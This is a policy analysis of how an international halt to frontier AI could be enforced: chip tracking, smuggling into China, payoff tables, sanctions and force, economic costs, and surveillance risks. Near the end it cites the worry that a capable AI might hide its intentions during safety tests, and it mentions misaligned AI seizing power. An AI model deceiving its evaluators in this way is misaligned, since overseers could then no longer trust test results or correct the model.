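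The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist and a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's own staff telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. In Reuters's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), independent experts also said that tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. In September 2026 CSET found that ping checks would also be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

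Nvidia has since moved towards the sponsors' position. On 30 November it announced that some foreign AI cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports what chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1% of the Nvidia chips shipped by the end of 2025. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but software that works when a customer cooperates may not work against a smuggler with physical access to the chip.

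The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises another objection, that location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on these chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that ping checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It adds that they would let the United States approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. The privacy reply does not fully answer the security objection, since even a simple program can contain a flaw. But a chip that only answers a timing message gives an attacker less to exploit than one that accepts commands.

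The Act would do little by itself to enforce a halt. It would apply to exported chips, but most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Officials also could not tell from a chip's location whether it was training a model, and the Act would give them no power to switch off a diverted chip.

Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. A government that wanted a halt could then refuse licences for forbidden work, at home and abroad. The security objection would be much stronger, because someone who stole the licensing keys might be able to shut down data centres around the world.

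## Countries that stay out and chips that are smuggled

A law like Foster's could cover American chips anywhere in the world, but not chips that another country designed and made for itself. A halt therefore depends on governments that may refuse to join, or may join and then cheat.

### Why each country might race

Countries face the same dilemma described earlier for companies, except that no court can punish a country that carries on. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to stop or race, and each scores the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is America's score and the second is China's.

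| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| America races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

America scores higher by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China stops, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and score 2, though each would have scored 3 if both had stopped.

These scores assume that winning the race is good for the winner. Suppose instead that both governments believe any race has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that destroys both countries, and that each scores the disaster at −100. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−100), or −6.4. The other scores fall in the same way, except the score for both countries stopping.

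| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America stops | 3, 3 | −9.1, −6.4 |
| America races | −6.4, −9.1 | −8.2, −8.2 |

America now prefers to stop if China stops, but it still races if China races, because its payoff from racing (−8.2) is slightly better than its payoff from stopping alone (−9.1). Each country will do whatever it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to stop.

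On these scores, America should stop if it thinks the chance that China will stop is more than about 9%. If both governments put the risk of disaster at only 2%, that chance would need to be about 48%. Inspections therefore matter most when governments are worried but not terrified. If both were certain that a race meant disaster, neither would gain by racing, whatever the other did.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any disaster bad enough, as long as both governments fear it. If America alone feared it, China's scores would still be those in the first table, so China would race and America would race in response.

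### How much time a partial halt would gain

As mentioned earlier, Scher and colleagues estimated about six months for an American pause and perhaps a couple of years for a joint pause that the two countries did not enforce on anyone else.

The first estimate still looks reasonable. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones. They are probably further behind American companies' unreleased models, but outsiders cannot measure that gap.

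The hardware gap is wider. The United States has roughly seven times as much of the compute sold since 2022 as China does. If the American stock has grown 2.5-fold a year, like the world's, then a little over two years ago it was as large as China's is now. Chinese developers trail by less than this, partly because they train on the outputs of stronger American models. If the United States paused, they would lose that advantage once they caught up.

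Six months is therefore an estimate of how long America would keep its lead, and superintelligence could still be years away when that lead ended. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from today's best models to superintelligence.

The estimate for a joint pause is harder to check because it depends on whichever country comes third. About 18% of the compute sold since 2022 is outside the United States and China. American companies own some of it and would have to obey an American law, so less would be available to a developer elsewhere.

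### Smuggling under American export controls

American export controls are the closest real-world test of whether governments can keep AI chips away from a country that wants them. Early measures restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. The performance limits described earlier followed in 2022 and 2023. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for Nvidia's H20, which fell within those limits. By then China had imported H20s with the combined computing capacity of about 220,000 H100s.

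CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took around 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The estimate extrapolates from known cases, so the true number could range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In the median estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

The total has since grown. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute. The estimate for 2025 alone is three times the one for 2024.

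Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first method starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The medians are fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but both methods rely on guesses about what investigators have missed. For the first, Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of the smuggling has come to light, though it allows that the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

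Court cases show how the smuggling works. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. According to the indictment, he helped set up dummy servers to convince a government inspector that machines already in China were still in storage. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Prosecutors also accuse a California man of sending $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to the same article.

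The government says it has charged 17 people in six such investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Investigations can be slow. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024, and the government had announced no charges against the company when it described the investigation publicly in November 2026. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites.

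Chinese companies can also rent chips they cannot import. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. American rules generally allowed this, but the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres is meant to stop it. The rule also requires licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that report what they send.

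The smuggled chips amount to about 3% of the world's AI compute. Export controls can still work with that much smuggling, because their purpose is to keep China's supply smaller than America's, but a halt could not. If someone put 1% of the smuggled capacity in one building and ran it at half speed, it would take less than two days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, while prosecutors have taken years to bring some smuggling cases.

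Smuggling would be harder under a halt that included China than it is under the present controls. Selling these chips inside China is now legal, so dealers can advertise them and the police have no reason to look for them. As a member, China would have to ban the trade and help find the chips. A production ban would also gradually cut off the smugglers' supply.

### Chinese chips and the machines that make them

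China is also replacing American chips with its own. Suppliers shipped about two million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia shipped 678,000, or 34% of the total, down 44% from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit had 7%. These figures count chips without adjusting for speed, so they overstate Huawei's share of the computing power.

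Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He also admits that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand there, let alone abroad.

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei's technology will soon link as many as 100,000 chips in one cluster. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training.

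Lithography is China's greatest weakness. Its fabs cannot buy EUV machines, so they use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that prints coarser patterns. Li reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV (*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026). The state-owned manufacturer plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (Soha, *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc*), while ASML makes 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). No chipmaker has confirmed that it uses the Chinese machines in production, and fitting a completely new machine into a production line normally takes at least two years.

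China is much further from making an EUV machine. Engineers finished a secret prototype in early 2025, and it has produced EUV light but no chips. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a separate light source, which it says produces more than 15 watts. ASML introduced 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

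The real difference is probably greater. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Langdao seems to measure the power where the light is created, whereas ASML measures what remains after a mirror has collected it. Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

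If China stayed out of a halt, the participating countries could keep Chinese chips well behind today's best for perhaps a decade by withholding chipmaking machines, parts and servicing, but they could not stop China from making AI chips. Huawei is on course to ship more than a million this year, although no Chinese fab has a working EUV machine. A determined government could build a very large training cluster from slower chips and accept the higher electricity bill.

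### Did the controls slow China or speed it up?

Prices are good evidence that the controls have hurt Chinese developers. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much, and risk losing their supplier to an arrest, if Huawei's chips were as good.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls made his company hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. Events in 2025 partly support him. ServerNews reports that the restrictions on the H20 alarmed Beijing, which then encouraged Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips. When Washington later allowed sales of the faster H200, it was too late to win many of those customers back. Xu tells customers that Huawei's chips are slower but that nobody abroad can cut off the supply. ASML's finance chief similarly predicts that tighter controls on chipmaking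 tools would push China to build its own.

Huang and ASML could be right even though both want to sell the restricted goods. A stronger objection than their commercial interest is that Beijing's own policy also explains Huawei's growth, since Beijing requires companies to seek approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. China might have promoted its own chips without American controls, though probably with less urgency and fewer willing customers.

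Both views can be right about different periods. The controls seem to have reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers in the 2020s while giving Chinese chipmakers the sales they need to compete in the 2030s. That shortage would help a two-year halt that left China out, but anyone enforcing a halt of several decades would have to deal with a complete Chinese chip industry that Western restrictions had helped to create.

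### The bills in Congress would tighten controls

Several members of Congress think the current export controls are too weak. In December 2025, senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would extend them for more than two years, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

Representative Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review exports of advanced chips to countries such as China and Russia, much as it reviews large arms sales. Lawmakers would have 30 days to examine a licence and could block the sale with a joint resolution. A House committee approved the bill 42–2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*.

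This bill now has a good chance of becoming law. Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act. Senator Jim Banks's version would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Leaders also agreed to attach the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. An earlier draft would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in Chinese fabs, but the current one would allow this with American permission.

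None of these bills would halt chip development, because Nvidia could keep designing faster chips and selling as many as it liked to American companies. Banks's previous bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers first choice. A government planning a halt could still use the same licences and pressure on ASML, but it would also have to restrict its own companies.

### Dean Ball's five questions

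In March 2026 Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst and former White House adviser, put five questions to people who want to pause or stop AI. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprints the questions, which are about an agreement between only the United States and China. Supporters had already answered some of them.

Ball first asks what would have to be true before the halt could end, who would decide, and what would happen if the two countries disagreed. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until researchers had solved the main problems of alignment, which they think could take decades. They also quote a public statement from late 2025 that asks for "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Neither standard is measurable, since neither specifies which experiment an official should run or how many scientists must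 agree.

They are clearer about who would decide. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Neither country could outvote the other, so a disagreement would presumably leave the limits in place. That is cautious, but it gives each country a veto over the other's progress. A government convinced that it had solved alignment might leave the agreement rather than wait for its rival to agree. Carlsmith's idea of separate safety standards for each level of ability would narrow these disputes to one level at a time.

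The second question is whether the United States would need capital controls to stop American investors from funding fabs, data centres or AI laboratories in other countries. Scher and colleagues instead propose export controls on AI chips and on what fabs need to make them. These would work fairly well for fabs, because an investor with $20 billion still cannot build an advanced one without ASML's machines. They would work less well for laboratories, which mostly need people and rented computers.

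Governments could also limit investment narrowly. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has restricted some American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies without controlling all movement of money. Under a bilateral halt, the two governments would need to extend such rules to investment in every country that might host the work.

Third, Ball asks whether the government would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers to stop them from working abroad. No supporter of a halt seems to have proposed that. Scher and colleagues mention visa bans, which keep people out of a country, as one way to pressure governments that refuse to cooperate. They also suggest paying researchers to do other work. That would give them a reason to stay, although an AI company abroad could offer far more money.

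A government can also forbid its citizens to do such work abroad while leaving them free to travel. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help make advanced chips at certain plants in China. An engineer who does so without one risks prosecution on returning home. That risk would deter people with families and property in America much more than people willing to emigrate for good.

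The fourth question, which Ball raises, is how supporters would deal with the fact that capital controls and travel bans are common in autocracies. Scher and colleagues accept some risk of authoritarian abuse to avoid a worse risk. David Krueger's plan to dismantle the chip supply chain would rely mainly on governments for enforcement, above all those of the United States and China. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* objects that enforcing such plans would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. Ball's question is hardest to answer for a halt between two countries, because a government must do more to keep researchers and investors at home when they have more places to go.

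Ball asks whether the agreement would therefore have to be global, or at least include every country that could host large data centres. Scher and colleagues say it would. A chip engineer who moved from California to a member country would find the same work illegal there, which removes most of the reason for passport and capital controls. But Ball's questions about money and people would apply again if even one capable country refused to join.

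### From sanctions to force

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. They would start with rewards, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and punish only governments that still refused. The punishments they mention are sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting the development of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky goes further and would allow airstrikes.

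| Measure | What it would involve | Who could resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Access to chips in monitored data centres, help with security | Countries with chips of their own |
| Withholding supplies | No AI chips, chipmaking machines or spare parts | China, and anyone China supplies |
| Economic pressure | Trade and banking sanctions, visa bans | Large economies, and countries already under sanctions |
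| Sabotage | Cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply | Governments with well-guarded or hidden sites |
| Force | Airstrikes on data centres or fabs | Countries with nuclear weapons or allies who have them |

Withholding supplies would be the most useful measure against most countries, because they can't make advanced chips. But it would work slowly, since a government could keep using its existing chips for years. Sanctions also take time, and they would work only if the country believed that members would lift them once it complied.

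Sabotage can work faster and is easier to deny. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but Iran repaired the plant and went on enriching uranium. A cyberattack on a data centre would probably also cause only a delay and lead the owner to guard the next one better. An attack on the centre's power supply could also cut off electricity to nearby homes and hospitals.

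An airstrike could destroy a large data centre, since such buildings are easy to find and hard to protect. But governments would have to be confident they had chosen the right site, and as the previous section explained, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a site is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A mistaken attack would kill people and could start a war. Warning the country first and demanding an inspection would reduce that risk but would give the owner time to move the trained model.

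The list assumes that the United States and China are on the same side. Together they could put enormous pressure on any third country. Neither could safely use force against the other, because both have nuclear weapons, and sanctions between them would badly damage both economies. If either country expelled the inspectors, the other's most believable response would be to restart its own AI training.

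That threat is useful only while both countries would rather keep the halt than win the race. It would have little effect on a government that thought it was already ahead, or on one that thought a race meant extinction and doubted its rival would start one.

Supporters of force reply that a government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would accept some risk of war to prevent it. That follows from their premise, but the threat would work only if the other government knew it was sincere. The most dangerous situation would be if America thought a Chinese data centre threatened human survival while China thought America was only trying to protect its lead.

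### Diplomacy in 2026

Trump's promise at the United Nations to encourage superintelligence shows how far the two governments are from sharing the fear described in the second payoff table. A commentary from the National University of Singapore calls a pause "structurally unlikely". Its evidence includes an American order that made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models on national security grounds. A government that guards a model as a strategic asset may be reluctant to stop building better ones, although fear of misuse could also lead it to accept limits.

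After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help prevent a mistaken attack even if the two countries never agreed to a halt.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included that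 promise. Inspectors could not enforce any of this, because neither government has said what it would stop doing.

On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

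These draft rules could give Beijing part of the legal power it would need to keep dangerous models out of countries that rejected a halt. But they exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, so a country that wanted to continue development alone could start with the Chinese models that anyone can already download.

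## Economic costs, concentrated power and surveillance

Governments able to enforce a halt would still have to decide whether it was worth the cost. Companies would cancel investment, shareholders would lose money, and people would wait longer for any benefits of better AI. Adding these losses together would count some of them twice, because share prices reflect expected profits, and some of those profits are the companies' portion of AI's future benefits.

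The losses also depend on the kind of halt.

| Law | Sales of AI chips | Existing AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Fall, but companies still buy chips to run models | Continue |
| Ban on better chip designs | Continue at first, then fall as owners have less reason to upgrade | Continue and can grow |
| Ban on making AI chips | Stop | Continue on ageing chips, with little room to grow |
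| Removal of existing chips | Stop | Mostly end |

The estimates below assume a ban on making AI chips, which would close a large industry but leave today's models running.

### Lost investment

Spending in the United States on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much this adds to American output. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to output abroad. The spending itself had therefore raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also made people richer and more willing to spend, and the two effects together added about 0.6% of GDP, or $200 billion a year.

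If both disappeared, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Output would then be roughly $250 billion a year lower, a real loss but far short of a recession. Furman warns that this is only one model. It also leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

A sudden ban could do more damage than the model implies, because companies have promised to spend far more than they have spent so far. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the company's latest quarterly rate. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (Hindustan Times).

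These commitments do not measure what a halt would cost. Anthropic would still want to rent existing chips to serve its customers, and suppliers could not charge it for equipment the law stopped them from delivering. But a company relying on rapid growth to pay its bills might fail if it could no longer grow, and its suppliers and lenders would share the loss.

Chipmakers would lose the most sales. Chen (2026), in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, puts worldwide sales of all chips at $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's data centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. At that rate, a ban would cost Nvidia about $430 billion a year in sales.

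Nvidia has also committed to pay its suppliers $390 billion, a growing share of it for memory. If a law stopped it from selling AI chips but left these contracts in force, it would have to pay for parts it could not use. Cancelling the contracts would shift the loss to suppliers such as memory makers, and government compensation would shift it to taxpayers.

Much of the harm would fall outside the United States. By May 2026 AI had helped push Taiwan's trade surplus to 24% of its GDP, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*. A production ban could cause a deep slump in Taiwan, whose government has direct authority over most of TSMC's plants. Other countries would probably have to pay Taiwan to take part.

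Cancelled investment is also not the same as lost wealth, because much of the money could pay for something else. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. Furman notes that other private investment has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP since 2023–24, and that extra demand from the boom tends to raise interest rates, which discourages house building. The loss from a ban would be whatever AI investment would have earned beyond the next best use of the money, and nobody knows that figure.

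### Cheaper phones and computers

Buyers of ordinary electronics would gain from a production ban. AI orders and long contracts now tie up about half of memory makers' capacity, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), which reports forecasts by the research firm IDC. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise from about $455 in 2025 to $682 in 2027, and sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million to about 180 million, so the memory shortage hurts poorer buyers most.

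If a halt returned phone prices to their 2025 level, the 953 million people expected to buy a phone in 2027 would save about $216 billion. That is an upper limit, because part of the price rise comes from manufacturers selling more expensive models. Most of the saving would be a transfer from memory makers, whose revenue IDC expects to grow four- to fivefold in 2026. The clearer gain would go to people who could afford a phone again.

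The relief would take time, because memory makers would have to convert production lines. But on the present course, IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, and thinks even the new factories due that year will supply AI first.

### Lost share value

Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to Furman. The seven have more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Big technology companies make up over a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If firms worth a third of the index lost two-thirds of their value, the index would fall by 22%.

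That would hurt pension savers badly, but it is a pessimistic case. Several of these companies earn most of their money from advertising, phones or software. Those that own data centres might gain, because nobody could make more of the chips inside them.

Share prices can also fall sharply without a halt. An index of chip companies dropped 12.25% on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). If a ban began to look likely, investors would sell before any vote, so legislators would face angry shareholders while still deciding.

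### Lost future benefits

Losing the benefits of future AI could be by far the largest cost of a halt, and it is the hardest to estimate. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity appeared small so far. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, and a technology can take years to change how companies work, so their finding is weak evidence about the 2030s.

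Medicine is one field where a delay could lead to more deaths. Cleveland Clinic doctors were already using AI in 2023 to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early. Earlier detection can save lives, but nobody knows how many more a better system would save.

Most proposed halts would let hospitals keep their current systems, but hospitals would lose later improvements. Under a production ban, they would also have to compete with other users for a fixed supply of chips.

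If better medical AI would save 20,000 lives a year and a halt delayed it by five years, 100,000 people would die who could have been saved. A halt that cut the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand would save about eight million lives on average, or 80 times as many. Someone who thinks that reduction in risk is realistic can therefore favour a halt and still take the medical deaths seriously. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is a personal judgement, and a halt might increase other dangers enough to cancel out the reduction.

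In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that each extra year of a halt would probably add less to safety than the one before, while the costs of delay kept growing. On his view, a short halt could be worthwhile even if a long one was not.

### Would a halt protect the largest companies?

Mittal fears that a pause would turn into a permit system like India's "License Raj", which the country was dismantling while Mittal was growing up there. Its permits and quotas were meant to stop the rich from dominating a poor country. But big companies hired lawyers and befriended officials, while rules written to protect small producers kept them too small to compete. Mittal expects the largest AI developers to gain a similar advantage, because regulators would need their technical help to write the rules and they could easily afford to comply.

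This objection is strong against the Sanders–Casar bill, under which developers would eventually need approval from a new department. It is weaker against the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Supporters can reply that a ban without permits applies to everyone equally. No company could buy an exemption, and the largest would give up the most because only they can afford the biggest runs.

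The agreement would still require approval for many training runs below that limit. A hundred H100s are enough for these runs, so many applicants would be universities and start-ups. A slow or expensive approval process would hurt them more than it would hurt Google.

Even rules that applied equally to every company would favor those already ahead. If the law banned large training runs tomorrow, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would keep the strongest models, and no newcomer could legally train a rival on the same scale. A ban on making AI chips would add to this advantage. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and anyone who needed more would have to rent it from them or from a few smaller owners.

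Better methods would normally erode this advantage. At the threefold yearly rate discussed earlier, a newcomer who stayed within the legal compute limit could, after about four years, match a model trained with 100 times that limit. A halt that also banned research would largely prevent this, so it would protect today's leaders the longest.

Models that anyone can download would limit what leading AI companies could charge. But if the United States alone stopped, the best of these models would increasingly be Chinese. Mittal reports that about seven in ten open models released in 2026 were based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

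The largest companies would probably still lose more than they gained. Their investors are paying for growth, and a secure share of a frozen market is worth much less. Governments could deal with the remaining advantage by regulating prices or taxing the extra profits, as some do with electricity networks.

### Could enforcement lead to tyranny?

Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett who helped draft the international agreement) raised a more serious objection in 2023.

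1. Chips and methods keep improving, so smaller and smaller groups become able to train dangerous AI.
2. Any country that breaks the halt could become enormously rich, so some will try.
3. A lasting halt therefore needs an authority that can watch people everywhere and overrule governments.
4. Such an authority might never give up its power, and nobody outside it could force it to.

Barnett supports the second step by comparing AI with tax havens. Most governments would benefit if every country charged a reasonable minimum tax, yet havens survive because each one profits by undercutting the rest. The reward for breaking an AI halt could be much greater than the reward for undercutting on taxes. Belrose adds that the objection doesn't depend on whether a global halt is possible, because the halt would fail if some countries stayed out, and the enforcer would be too powerful if none could.

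The first step matters most because it determines how many people the authority would have to watch. The table starts with a model that takes 100,000 AI chips to train today and shows how long better methods would take to reduce that number if the chips themselves stopped improving.

| Chips needed | Tenfold gain a year | Threefold gain a year | Threefold rate, slowed to a tenth by a research ban | Whom inspectors would have to watch |
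|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 years | 6 years | 63 years | Thousands of companies and universities |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 105 years | Anyone with a few powerful gaming computers |

These figures extrapolate recent trends a long way, and a single chip might not have enough memory for such a model, however fast it was. They still show that the danger of a police state depends heavily on what the law stops besides training. A cap on training that did not restrict chips or research could require very intrusive surveillance within a decade or so. A halt that also stopped chips from improving and outlawed the research would require close monitoring of several thousand specialists from the start, but it might be generations before enforcement required searching people's homes.

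Two precedents give some reason to doubt the third step. American regulators stopped nearly all construction of nuclear power plants without a police state, and ordinary laws have so far kept human cloning from becoming an industry. But AI could be harder to restrict. It could become easier to hide than a nuclear plant, which nobody can build in secret at home, and far more valuable than human cloning, which a government can give up without falling behind its rivals.

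### The reply: unrestrained AI concentrates power too

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would gather AI hardware into monitored sites and track researchers. They accept that governments could abuse parts of it, but think the present course carries far more risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A halt would give countries time to decide who should control such a system.

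They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow powers, openness about how officials use them, and joint control by several countries.

The last safeguard has a gap, because the United States and China would watch each other closely for cheating but would have little reason to stop each other from using the same tools against their own citizens. If a member state also took away researchers' passports and blocked investment abroad, as Dean Ball fears, people who objected would find it harder to leave.

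The reply about one to ten people also applies only if somebody solves alignment, which Scher and colleagues think is unlikely before the first superintelligence. If alignment failed, the AI would hold the power, and the case for a halt would rest on the risk of extinction instead. A halt would prevent both outcomes, so this does not defeat their argument. But someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has little reason to accept the argument from either concentrated power or extinction.

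Much of the dispute concerns what would happen without a halt. A body of inspectors answerable to several governments looks much safer than the alternative if AI is about to give a handful of people unlimited power. But if AI is more likely to spread among many competing companies and countries, the inspectors could become the world's greatest concentration of power.

The two sides also disagree about whether governments could later take away the inspectors' powers. Democracies often keep surveillance laws longer than promised but can repeal them, whereas voters could not remove an international council that had become too strong. Barnett also worried about lasting damage to public trust, noting that political attitudes in eastern Germany still differ from those in the west decades after communist rule ended. He accepted that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI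 catastrophe, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

### Who decides when a halt ends?

A halt that ended on time would be much less likely to turn into tyranny. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest several possible conditions for lifting restrictions:

- years of success by alignment researchers in solving the problems they take on;
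- an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a single, globally monitored project to develop AI with caution.

World leaders could add further conditions for ending the halt, such as a plan to deal with mass unemployment. Each addition would give somebody another reason to prolong the halt.

The condition about consensus may be the hardest to meet. Researchers would have to show that a method works on systems far stronger than any the law allows them to build. Belrose thinks researchers learn most from advanced models, so a halt could keep them from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. Barnett says a capable AI might hide its intentions during tests, in which case no number of good results would prove it safe. He doubts that developers could meet such a standard even in decades.

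The agreement's Executive Council would presumably judge whether the conditions for ending the halt had been met, but it would need expert advice. AI companies' employees would profit from an early end, while some safety researchers might lose their funding if the problem were declared solved. A panel drawn from both groups would still have to decide how much disagreement a consensus allows.

Barnett expects a temporary moratorium to be extended by default, because no test is likely to settle whether it should end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. He also thinks that the longer a halt lasted, the more nervous the hardware overhang would make governments about lifting it.

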